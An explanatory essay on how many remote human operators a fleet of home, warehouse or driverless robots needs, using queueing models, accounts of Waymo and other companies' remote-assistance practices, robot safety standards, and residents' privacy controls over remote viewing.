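If the case of no robots has a weight of 1, the weights for one to five robots are 5, 12.5, 20.8, 26.0 and 26.0. Together with the 1, these add up to about 91.4. The weight for six robots is 21.7, and each later weight is 5/6 of the one before, so all the weights from six robots upwards add up to 21.7 × 6 = 130.2. The chance that a new request finds all six operators busy is 130.2 / (91.4 + 130.2), or about 0.59. In general, this chance is:

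*P* = *B* / (*S* + *B*), where *B* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*) and *S* is the sum of *a*^*k* / *k*! from *k* = 0 to *c* − 1

A robot that finds all six operators busy will, on average, also find five robots waiting ahead of it. If robots get help in order of arrival, the operators have to complete six requests before its turn comes. Together they complete two a minute, so it waits three minutes on average. The general formula for this wait is 1 / (*c*μ − λ). Counting the robots that get help at once, the mean wait is:

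*W* = *P* / (*c*μ − λ) = 0.59 × 3 minutes ≈ 106 seconds

The chance of waiting longer than a time *t* is *P* × e^(−(*c*μ − λ)*t*). With six operators, the chance of waiting longer than 30 seconds is about 50 per cent.

| Operators | Time each is busy | Chance of any wait | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | near certain | grows without limit | near certain |
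| 6 | 83% | 59% | 106 seconds | 50% |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 29 seconds | 23% |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 10 seconds | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 1 second | 1.6% |

With five operators, the queue grows without limit because the operators fall behind when several robots call at once and cannot work ahead during quiet minutes. A seventh operator cuts the mean wait by 77 seconds, an eighth by another 19, and the ninth and tenth together by about 9 more.

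Unlike the model, a real fleet has a fixed number of robots. A robot that is waiting for or getting help sends no new requests, so requests slow down as the queue grows. If each of the 100 robots sends one request per hour of running time, a version of the model that accounts for this gives a mean wait of about 51 seconds with six operators and 17 seconds with seven. With five, the wait levels off at about three minutes. The table is therefore too pessimistic when operators are nearly always busy. But it also assumes independent requests, so it is too optimistic if a power cut stops 20 robots at once.

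In both versions, a small error in the estimated service time changes the mean wait a great deal when there are few operators to spare. If operators need 30 seconds more than planned to understand each scene, a request takes three and a half minutes instead of three. With six operators, the mean wait in the Erlang model then rises from 106 seconds to more than 19 minutes, because the operators are busy 97 per cent of the time. In the version with 100 robots, it rises from 51 seconds to 137. A company could easily make an error of this size if it counts only the time operators spend steering.

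Planners therefore leave some slack. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the same formula to repair robots in orbit, with the robots in place of the operators. It recommends planning for them to be busy no more than 60 to 70 per cent of the time, because close to 100 per cent any burst of work or failed repair can cause very long delays. Human operators also need slack to perform well. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. With a limit of 70 per cent, the home fleet needs eight operators, since seven would be just over it.

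The number of helpers needed also depends on the service target. Hampshire and colleagues assumed ten minutes of help per request and one request for every 11,000 miles driven. Under these assumptions, Buffalo in New York State would have a load of about 5, like the home fleet. It would need 13 remote drivers to answer 99.9 per cent of requests immediately, but 35 to keep the average wait to 20 seconds among the vehicles that have to wait. With 13, very few vehicles wait, but those that do wait more than a minute on average. A company that promises short average waits should say whether its average includes the robots that get help immediately.

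### Sharing operators across the whole fleet

A company can also shorten waits by changing how it groups its operators. Suppose each of its ten operators looks after ten home robots. Each operator is busy only about half the time, but a robot whose operator is busy with another must wait even if the other nine operators are free. The mean wait is nearly two minutes, but it falls to about one second if all ten operators share all 100 robots.

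Large fleets need fewer operators per robot than small ones because, when many robots share many operators, some robots tend to need little help while others need a lot. Hampshire and colleagues estimate that people in the New York metropolitan area drive about 17 times as many miles as those around Buffalo, but that the area needs only eight times as many remote drivers to meet the 99.9 per cent target.

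Sharing operators has a drawback that the queue model leaves out. An operator who always looks after the same ten homes learns where the furniture is and which drawer sticks, and may therefore understand each scene sooner. But the time saved would have to be very large to make up for a wait of nearly two minutes. A company could get some of the benefit of both arrangements by sending each request to the operator who knows the home if that person is free, and otherwise to anyone else.

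### Urgent requests with six operators

Now suppose the software marks one request in ten as urgent. A free operator always takes an urgent request before an ordinary one, but operators finish helping one robot before moving to another.

When all six operators are busy, one of them becomes free every 30 seconds on average. Since a new request finds all of them busy 59 per cent of the time, the average delay until an operator is free is 0.59 × 30, or about 17.6 seconds. An urgent request may also have to wait for other urgent ones, which take up 8.3 per cent of the operators' total time. An ordinary request has to wait for both kinds. The mean waits are:

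urgent: 17.6 / (1 − 0.083) ≈ 19 seconds

ordinary: 19.2 / (1 − 0.833) ≈ 115 seconds

The average over all requests is 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 115, which is still about 106 seconds. Ranking shortens the wait for each urgent robot by about 87 seconds and lengthens it for each ordinary robot by about 10. This is well worth it if the urgent robots are holding glass and the others are standing at closed doors.

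But 59 per cent of urgent requests still have to wait, and about 23 per cent wait more than 30 seconds. Operators could nearly eliminate these waits by interrupting ordinary requests to take urgent ones. The interrupted robots would then need help again, though, and an operator would have to work out their situation a second time.

If the software wrongly marks an urgent robot as ordinary, the robot waits 115 seconds on average. That is six times the 19 seconds it would wait if marked correctly, and longer than if the fleet did not rank its robots at all. Suppose the software makes this mistake with one urgent robot in ten, and marks an equal number of ordinary robots urgent. The average wait for the truly urgent robots is then 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 115, or about 29 seconds, the same as with seven operators and no ranking. If the software misses three urgent robots in ten, the average is 48 seconds.

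A fairly accurate ranking therefore helps urgent robots about as much as one extra operator does, and it costs much less, which is a strong argument for using it. But the extra operator also cuts the wait for ordinary robots from 115 seconds to 29 and helps the robots that the software has misjudged. The company can do both, and with seven operators and a perfect ranking, urgent robots wait about 9 seconds and ordinary ones about 31.

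Ranking also loses much of its value if too many robots count as urgent. If the software marks half of all requests urgent, those requests wait 30 seconds on average and the rest wait three minutes. With ten operators and one request in ten marked urgent, however, the queue is so short that the two groups' average waits differ by less than a second. Ranking is most useful when there are too few operators, but its mistakes also do the most harm then.

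### When operators are not the bottleneck

*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) compares the effects of rules and capacity in a more detailed simulation, using records of 33,079 transport requests at a German hospital. Two robots share the deliveries with human porters, who also load the robots, receive their deliveries and free robots that fail. The paper tests two rules for deciding whether a robot or a porter should take each delivery.

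Neither rule reliably improved the service. Across 12 scenarios in which the hospital could handle two lift journeys at a time, the more elaborate rule changed the share of late deliveries by between −0.16 and +1.36 percentage points compared with using porters alone. Capacity mattered far more, and in one scenario without robots, doubling the number of lift journeys the hospital could handle at once cut the share of late deliveries from 55 to 3 per cent.

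This supports the case for more capacity, but only partly supports the case for more staff. With the larger lift capacity, roughly doubling the number of porters cut late deliveries from 5.9 to 3.2 per cent. With the smaller capacity, it cut them from 73 to 55 per cent, but the average wait for a lift rose from about 25 to 37 minutes because more porters were competing for them. Similarly, extra remote operators would do little for a home fleet whose fallen robots are all waiting for one technician with a van.

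The experiment also did not test ranking directly, because its rules chose who made each delivery, not which stuck robot got help first. The robots made at most a few hundred of about 11,000 deliveries a month, so the rules had little chance to make a difference. The researchers also had to assume the hospital's staffing, deadlines and lift capacity because they had no data on them.

### What the fleet learns from each request

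Hoque and colleagues at Berkeley have a good reply to the queueing argument. They point out that most queueing research on this problem assumes that the robots' policies never change. The arrival rate λ is therefore fixed in the Erlang formula, but in a fleet that learns, the choice of which robot to help can change it.

The effect could be large. If a company ranks its robots so well that they send a fifth fewer requests after some months of training, the load falls from 5 to 4. With six operators, the mean wait then falls from 106 seconds to about 26, which is slightly better than hiring a seventh operator would achieve.

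More staff can also speed up learning, because an available operator can demonstrate a task to a robot that would otherwise have to wait. A company with more operators less often has to choose between helping the robot that offers the most useful examples and helping the one in most danger.

A company has to answer its robots' requests for help at the current rate while it collects the data that might make those requests less frequent. If it hires only enough operators for the load it expects after it trains the robots on that data, they will face the longest waits in the first months, when they are least reliable.

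## The view that a robot must be safe even if nobody answers

Even a well-staffed fleet will sometimes have no operator free. With ten operators for the 100 home robots, about 4 per cent of requests come when everyone is busy, or roughly four an hour. Connections also fail, and operators make mistakes. Companies that run driverless vehicles therefore argue that remote help should make a vehicle more useful, but that preventing injuries should never depend on it.

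In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told a US senator that if no specialist answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, "the safety of the truck should not be affected". The truck would make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) takes the same position and adds that the car can reject an agent's advice. Waymo also told the senator that its cars' requests for help aren't meant for avoiding collisions, and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent replies.

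A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows this division of work. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a child, who reported minor injuries. According to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, a remote agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent helped after the collision, but only the car could have braked in time to soften it.

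### Network delay and the wait for a person

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote operations, including how long vehicles wait for help. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) lists the network delays they reported, which are the times a message takes to travel one way between vehicle and operator.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case reported |
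|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 milliseconds | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the operator, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice.

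Even the shorter delays are too long for an operator to prevent many household accidents. A jug that slips off a counter 90 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds. If a home robot's connection were like Waymo's to its centres abroad, the picture would take 0.25 seconds to reach the operator and the command would take another 0.25 seconds to return, which is too late even if the operator reacted instantly. With Waymo's US delay, the operator would have 0.13 seconds to see the jug slip, decide what to do and move.

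A robot usually waits far longer for a free operator than for a signal to cross the network. With six operators for the 100 home robots, the mean wait is 106 seconds, about 350 times as long as a network round trip of 0.3 seconds. A faster network would help an operator steer smoothly but would barely shorten the robot's wait.

The senator had asked for the average and worst-case time from a request until a person starts to help. In the published letters, only Waymo indicated how long the full wait is, saying that advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but it gave no worst case. A company that relies on operators to prevent injuries would need to know its worst case, because someone could be hurt during a long wait even if the average is short.

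Relying on an operator also adds steps that can fail. Suppose a robot can avoid scalding someone only by getting help. It has to notice the danger, connect, find an operator free in time and receive the right answer. If, to use invented figures, these steps succeed independently 95, 99, 90 and 98 per cent of the time, the chance that all four succeed is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 83 per cent, so help fails in roughly one case in six. A robot that can stop safely by itself only has to notice the danger and have working brakes, so it fails in about one case in 20. The principle doesn't help when a robot fails to notice the danger, because the robot will neither stop nor call an operator.

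### What the companies would not disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often people intervene. In its letter, Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued, fairly, that the raw number of requests reveals little about the car's performance, since the car resolves most of them itself. But Waymo also withheld the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan, which Markey had requested as well.

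Motional disclosed that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 the share had fallen to about 6 per cent because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These are shares of an unknown total, so they don't show how often its cars need a person.

The rate of intervention would not prove that a vehicle is safe or unsafe without help. The most direct evidence would be a record of what each vehicle did when nobody answered its request in time, but none of the letters includes one. When Markey published the findings, his office said that he had asked the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to investigate and was preparing a bill with standards for network delay and reporting.

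### Wrong advice beside a school bus

The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The main evidence against this is in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB's account is preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the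 safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Markey's staff asked whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. This seems unlikely, because Waymo's usual delay to its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and another vehicle had time to pass the bus between the car's request and the agent's answer. A picture a fraction of a second old would probably have shown the same flashing lights.

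The car had already stopped, so it could have waited safely for an answer. It became dangerous when it received a wrong one. The case undermines the claim that the vehicle will reject bad advice, but it doesn't refute the claim that a vehicle can be safe without advice.

A vehicle can reject advice that conflicts with what it detects. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. In Austin, though, the car asked about the fact that made it unsafe to go, so it had no reliable reading of its own to check the answer against. A home robot that asked whether a pan was cool enough to hand to a child would have the same problem, unless it could measure the temperature.

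A company could reduce this risk by letting the robot act at once on an answer that keeps it stopped, but requiring a second operator to agree before it leaves a safe stop near a person. The second check would take more of the operators' time, so it makes sense only for questions where a wrong answer could injure someone.

### What a safe stop requires of a robot with arms

A car can often pull over and switch off. Whether a robot with arms can do something similar depends on how it stays upright, what it is holding and who is nearby.

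A robot can wait for a helper most safely when it is clear of people and its grippers are empty. A caged warehouse arm can cut power to its motors, hold its joints with brakes and wait all night. A wheeled home robot can fold its arm, brake its wheels and wait in much the same way. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that its fall after a power cut may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

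Standing still is therefore only a temporary stop for a two-legged robot. With 20 minutes of battery left, it can stand through a three-minute wait for an operator, but not through a whole afternoon while the householder is out. It needs to be able to finish its step, sit or kneel somewhere stable, and only then switch off its motors, all without help.

A robot is harder to stop safely when it is holding something. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, reports that the new version of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, requires a normal stop that does not, for example, release the load unintentionally. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* lists position holding among the topics of the 2025 edition. If a caged arm drops a heavy box, the fence should keep people from being under it.

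A kitchen robot that stops while holding a pan of hot oil at the height of a child's head can be dangerous even if its grip is firm. It should put the pan down first, just as a driverless car should leave the traffic lane before it parks. To make this possible, the robot could choose a place to set down each hot or heavy object before lifting it, and keep that place within reach throughout the movement. A two-legged robot must also put the pan down before it kneels, because the load affects its balance and makes kneeling unsafe.

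A robot that stops and locks its brakes can trap or hurt someone. A cage normally keeps people away from a warehouse arm, but a wheeled robot that stops in a doorway can trap a wheelchair user in a room. If it has pinned someone's hand against a worktop, holding still prolongs the injury. The person needs a way to release the brakes and push the robot aside. A two-legged robot could collapse on the person if its joints were released, so it has to be able to step back under its own power.

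### What robot standards cover

The standard for home robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition dates from 2014. By June 2026, the final draft of its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting approval. A 2024 draft has clauses on power failure, stopping, braking, restarting, instability while carrying loads, and moving a robot in an emergency. It also has clauses on wireless command devices and on using one device to command several robots, both of which matter to a fleet with remote operators.

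Under that draft, designers work out how reliable a safety function must be from the severity of the possible harm, its probability, and whether a person could avoid it. An operator who may be busy for an unknown number of minutes would be hard to fit into this calculation, whereas engineers can measure the failure rate of a brake or a force limit on the robot itself. The draft mainly covers human safety, so a robot that safely stops after smashing a jug in an empty kitchen could still be a poor product.

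A separate ISO standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. Work on it began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting. The standard covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces closed to the public, and leaves home robots to standards such as ISO 13482. It does not cover the hazards of inherently dangerous loads, such as acids or molten metal.

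The balancing-robot draft also leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by a person. It would seem to cover a warehouse humanoid that usually walks by itself and occasionally needs teleoperation, but not one that an operator steers all day. Yet both could fall over if the connection failed in the middle of a step.

### When the connection fails

In remote advice, a robot that stops before asking for help can stay stopped if the connection fails. The driverless-car companies also plan for failures while a car is moving. Waymo says in its letter that its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional says its cars move to or stay in a safe position and come to a controlled stop, and that it may send staff to a car nobody can help remotely. Nuro says its vehicles automatically enter a safe state.

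Teleoperation is riskier because the operator may be in the middle of a movement when the video freezes. Tesla's letter says that its operators may drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. They can start only when the car is stationary, and the system first checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition. May Mobility does not allow remote driving, and its system blocks expired commands.

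A teleoperated home robot could use similar safeguards. Each command would carry the time it was sent, and the robot would discard any that arrived too late. If no fresh command arrived within a set time, the robot would stop following the operator's commands and use its own procedure for putting down whatever it held. The robot itself would enforce limits on speed and force, so neither a lost connection nor an operator's mistake could switch them off.

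### When stopping does harm

Critics of the principle can point to cases where a stopped machine is itself a danger. In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill on how driverless vehicles should behave around emergency crews. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the bill followed incidents in which Waymo cars had delayed emergency responders, and that Waymo cars had also blocked traffic during a blackout in San Francisco. The bill's supporters want national standards that keep driverless vehicles from impeding emergency operations, according to *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

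The companies also recognise that a car may stop in a bad position. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that staff can promptly move such a car instead of waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo's response team can make a stopped car move at 2 mph from a fast lane onto the shoulder, though by February 2026 it had done this only in training. Markey's staff add that pulling over works only if the car can get off the road without the guidance it requested.

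In a home, a robot might freeze with a hot iron on a shirt, or halfway through helping someone out of a chair. Defenders of the principle can reply that it requires the robot to reach a safe state, which may take some movement. The ironing robot should lift the iron, stand it upright and then stop. The robot at the chair should be able to finish the lift or lower the person again on its own. If it can't do either, the company shouldn't let it start. As a result, the people who most need a robot's help in standing up may have to do without it until the robot can manage an interrupted lift.

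Programming a robot to get out of the way can also make it behave unsafely. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then set off again too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes classified a stopped car as being in the bus's way and moved it on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, and no collisions.

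Waymo finished installing a correction in November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA was examining whether the correction had worked, since most of the incidents happened after it. The Austin car was one of these later cases, and it left a safe stop because a remote helper gave it wrong advice. In the recall, the car's own software caused the same error.

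A home robot needs a similar rule for when to move aside, and the safer default depends on what is around it. If a person is touching it, an unexpected movement could crush a hand, so the robot should normally hold still or yield to a push. If it is alone in a doorway with clear floor behind it, it can back away slowly.

Robots will still make some harmful stops that they can't resolve themselves. If only an operator can end them, the operator is performing a safety function, and the company has to guarantee a response time. This becomes harder as robots grow more cautious, because they stop and call more often. In the Erlang model with six operators, 10 per cent more requests would raise the mean wait from 106 seconds to nearly five minutes. The longer wait matters little if the robot is parked in a corner, but someone trapped behind a robot in a doorway needs a brake release within reach.

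## The view that householders should control remote access

The rules for ranking, staffing and stopping robots assume that an operator may look through a robot's cameras whenever the robot sends a request. This is reasonable in a warehouse, where the company runs the building and the staff know about the cameras. In a home, the operator is a stranger who may see a child, somebody half-dressed or a bank letter on the kitchen table. A fourth view of remote help is that residents should decide when an operator connects and how much the operator can see.

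Reece goes further, arguing that a home robot isn't ready for sale until it can work entirely by itself, without sending anything it sees out of the home. A milder view, which the robot maker 1X has partly adopted, is that remote help is acceptable if a resident agrees to it first.

### What the robot's scores leave out

The uncertainty and risk scores that trigger a request don't measure whether anyone minds being seen. Relying on uncertainty may even make robots more likely to call an operator during people's most private moments, because these are the moments people are least likely to have let a robot record, and so they are unfamiliar to it. For example, a robot may call an operator because it has never encountered someone being sick on a bathroom floor.

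Residents also can't take back what an operator or a company has already seen. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), the privacy lawyer Kathleen McGee says that home robots collect everything from where people keep their dish soap to live video of the household, including its children. She says that once a company has trained a model on such data, undoing it completely is virtually impossible. Refusing access before an operator connects therefore protects residents far better than asking for deletion afterwards.

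TechRadar also asked its WhatsApp followers about a home robot that people could control remotely and that learned from household data. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and 121 were in favour. The question combined remote control with training on household data, so the answers don't show how many people would refuse a remote operator alone.

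### What NEO's owners can control

NEO is a two-legged home robot made by 1X. The company's product page, *NEO*, describes a robot that works by itself by default. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a session with a company operator, called a "1X Expert". Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) describe the same arrangement in *NEO Home Robot* and say that the robot learns from the session while the chore gets done. The owner therefore starts the session, whereas Fleet-DAgger uses a score to start one.

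Owners must also actively consent each time an Expert connects, according to AI News, and can set the hours when operators may take control, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. The Robot Report adds that 1X promised no-go zones and a way to blur people's faces. Lights in the robot's ear rings show that a remote session is running. This helps because people near a robot often can't tell whether software or a remote person controls it, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out. Guests who have never seen the owner's app can see the lights, but they need someone to explain what the lights mean.

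The documents buyers accept when they pay the $200 deposit contain none of these promises. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) bind buyers to the company's privacy policy and leave the terms of sale until purchase. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers names, payments, cookies and other data from the company's website, but does not mention the robot's video or its operators. It says the website is not directed at children, although a robot in a family home would film children every day. The terms of sale may contain firmer commitments, and buyers can get the deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to purchase.

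In its FAQ, quoted by TechRadar, 1X says it uses data from real tasks to improve NEO, but does not sell this data or build profiles of owners, and lets them opt out.

Few residents, if any, can have tested these controls in daily life. In spring 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported that robots from the new factory were going to internal testing before customer deliveries began. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year. In October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* described NEO as already on sale but working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

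It is hard to tell how much of the work operators do. NEO did nothing autonomously when it performed chores for a Wall Street Journal reporter in 2025, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, predicted in the same interview that it would do most household tasks by itself when it shipped. But The Jerusalem Post reported that he admitted operators would do most of the work at first. 1X's product page gives no percentage and lists only walking to a person and putting away dishes as "Autonomous".

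If operators do most of the chores, rather than helping only when the robot occasionally gets stuck, an owner who refuses remote sessions may have bought a $20,000 robot that does very little. Børnich has openly acknowledged this trade-off. He told the Journal that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 does so "because you're okay with that social contract", and that the robot becomes more useful as owners share more data.

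### Other robots with remote help

Weave, which makes the laundry-folding robot, gives residents less say over individual sessions. Its first model, Isaac 0, stays in one place. Jungco reports that operators can see through cameras on the robot's head and wrists, while New Atlas quotes Weave as saying that it collects no audio. Operators see much less of a home through a fixed robot than through one that moves around, and Isaac 0's operators connect only for brief corrections. Isaac 0 had worked for more than 2,000 hours in the field by the time its successor launched, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*.

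The successor, Isaac 1, moves around the home on wheels. Weave promises in its FAQ, which Reece quotes, to use teleoperation "when needed to guarantee we complete tasks". The quoted sentence does not mention the resident's approval. Noqta reports that the robot has a hardware feature for disabling its camera, but that Weave has not fully disclosed how operators get access. A hardware switch is harder for a hacker or a software fault to override than a setting in an app. But with its camera off, the robot can neither work normally nor show an operator what is wrong.

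Tau Robotics hires out robot housekeepers in San Francisco for $30 an hour. In KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, the company's chief executive says a human operator and AI jointly control each robot. The Gadgeteer (2026) reports that Tau's terms require an adult to stay at home for the whole visit and prohibit key handoffs and door codes. The resident can then see what the robot is doing and object immediately. Tau also restricts its live video to an operator station in its own facility, bars facial recognition, and gives the outside firm that labels its footage view-only access. But staff can view saved video from elsewhere, and Tau admits that deleting footage will not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

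Tau avoids some risks by limiting its robots' tasks as well as what remote operators can see. Its robots do not handle medication or cash, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Gatsby, a competing service in the same city, uses other companies' humanoids and promises to replace anything they damage. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that Gatsby has not fully explained what a remote operator can see or whether it keeps the video.

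### Booking an operator in advance

Booked sessions make demand easier to manage. Suppose 100 households each want an operator for an hour, and the company offers sessions across ten hours of the day. If bookings spread evenly, ten operators can serve everyone without a queue. If 60 of the households insist on the same two hours in the evening, the company needs 30 operators for those hours. It can prevent this by closing a slot once it is full, though some households will have to wait until another day.

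Booked sessions take a lot of operators' time. In the example fleet of 100 home robots, each robot needs three minutes of help per hour of work. An operator who stays with one robot for a booked hour spends 20 times as long on it. This may be worthwhile when the operator is teaching the robot a new chore or when the robot can do very little alone. Tau plans to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027, according to CBS News. If each cleaning still took one operator an hour, Tau would need 25 operators working 40 hours a week, before allowing for breaks or late finishes.

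A booking also can't cover unexpected problems. If NEO catches its arm in a cupboard at 10 a.m. and the next session is at 6 p.m., it waits eight hours, even if every operator is idle. A company could keep a few operators free for such cases, but they could help only if the resident had agreed to unbooked sessions or could approve one immediately.

### Thirty seconds for a reply

Suppose the 100 robots ask for help whenever they need it, as before, but a resident has to approve each session. The software sends a request to the resident's phone, and the reply takes 30 seconds. The effect on the wait depends on when the software sends the request.

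If the robot asks the resident before it joins the queue, the reply time adds to the wait. The queue does not grow, because requests still reach the operators at the same average rate and just as irregularly. With six operators, the mean wait rises from 106 to 136 seconds.

If the operator takes the call first and then sits waiting for permission, the effect can be much larger. Every request now occupies an operator for three and a half minutes instead of three, and the load rises from 5 to 5.83. The Erlang C model gives these mean times from the robot's request to the start of help:

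| Operators | No approval needed | Resident approves before the robot joins the queue | Operator waits while the resident decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 106 seconds | 136 seconds | about 20 minutes |
| 7 | 29 seconds | 59 seconds | 131 seconds |
| 8 | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 61 seconds |
| 10 | 1 second | 31 seconds | 34 seconds |

The 20 minutes is an overestimate, and the figure is closer to 167 seconds in the version of the model with a fixed number of robots. Either way, a company can save its operators a lot of idle time by asking the resident first. It can also shorten the wait slightly by letting the robot hold a place in the queue while the resident decides. With six operators, most robots that have to queue would wait longer than 30 seconds anyway, so the mean wait could fall from 136 seconds to about 120.

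Not all residents will reply within 30 seconds. Suppose that out of every 100, 80 reply in 30 seconds, 15 take ten minutes because they are driving or in a meeting, and five never reply. The average reply time, among those who reply, is two minutes. Unanswered requests never reach the operators, so the queue is shorter, and with six operators the mean wait in it falls to 72 seconds. Robots that get help therefore wait about 192 seconds on average. Adding operators could remove at most 72 seconds of that wait, and would not help the five robots whose owners never replied.

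Approval also limits what ranking can achieve, because the software can send an operator only to a robot whose resident has agreed. With six operators, ranking cut the mean wait of an urgent robot to 19 seconds. If residents took two minutes to reply, that mean would rise to 139 seconds, longer than every robot waited with no ranking or approval.

Frequent requests may make approval meaningless. A robot that works eight hours a day and asks for remote help once an hour will send its owner eight requests a day. Owners may tire of these, as operators do, and many will probably soon tap "approve" without checking who is in the room. Setting permitted hours once, as NEO's owners reportedly can, avoids the repeated requests, but owners then have to guess in advance when they will want privacy.

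### What blurring and no-go zones hide

A less detailed picture protects the residents, but the operator needs enough detail to do the job. The amount needed depends on what the software hides.

Reports differ on how much of a person NEO's software can blur. The Robot Report mentions blurred faces, while The Jerusalem Post says that owners can have whole figures blurred. If the software blurs only the face, the operator can still see a person's hands and keep the robot's arm away from them. If it blurs the whole body, a toddler reaching towards the gripper may appear only as a vague patch at the edge of the picture. The operator may also be unable to tell whether somebody on the floor is playing with a dog or has collapsed.

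A safer filter would replace each person with a plain outline that keeps the position of the head, arms and hands. The robot's software could still use the unfiltered picture to stay clear of people, so their safety would not depend on what the operator could make out. But if the software fails to recognise somebody, for example because they are under a blanket, it will neither replace them with an outline nor keep the robot away from them.

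Blurring people also leaves much of a home in view. Medicine bottles, family photographs and an open laptop can reveal as much as a face. Hiding these objects is hard because the operator sometimes needs to read a label or a screen. A robot that is unsure which of two bottles to put away could send a close-up of both with a question, which would show the operator less of the room than live video. The operator would then be giving remote advice, and could answer in a few seconds.

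The two descriptions of no-go zones also lead to different problems. According to The Robot Report, the robot never goes into these areas. If the bedroom is one of them, the robot can't get stuck there, but it also can't make the bed. According to Ynetnews, the robot isn't allowed to enter these areas under remote control. If it went in by itself to put away clothes and jammed a drawer, the operator might be unable to help. The company could make an exception that lets the operator steer the robot out by the shortest route while seeing only the floor and the doorway.

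A no-go zone limits where the robot moves, but its camera can still see through an open bedroom door. To hide the room, the software would have to black it out in the picture, which is harder because the room moves across the image whenever the robot turns its head.

Any of these filters may slow the operator down, and an extra 30 seconds per request would add as much to the load as waiting for approval does. A company that introduces blurring therefore needs to remeasure service times before deciding how many operators to have on duty.

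### Limits on who may watch

Residents may also care who the operator is. Some will accept only people who work at the company's own site, and others only women, or the same few people each time. Companies set limits too. 1X's Experts work in the United States, according to AI News, and Tau keeps its live video inside one facility. Such rules make it easier to supervise operators and find out who saw what. They also prevent a company from covering night shifts with staff in another time zone.

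Each restriction divides the operators into groups that can't help with one another's queues, so the fleet loses some of the benefit of sharing them. Suppose eight operators serve the 100 home robots, with a mean wait of 10 seconds. If half the households accept only one group of four operators and the other half accept only the other four, the mean wait rises to 38 seconds. With four groups of two operators, each serving 25 robots, it rises to 115 seconds. In the version of the calculation with a fixed number of robots, the mean wait with four groups is 72 seconds, still several times as long as with all eight operators together.

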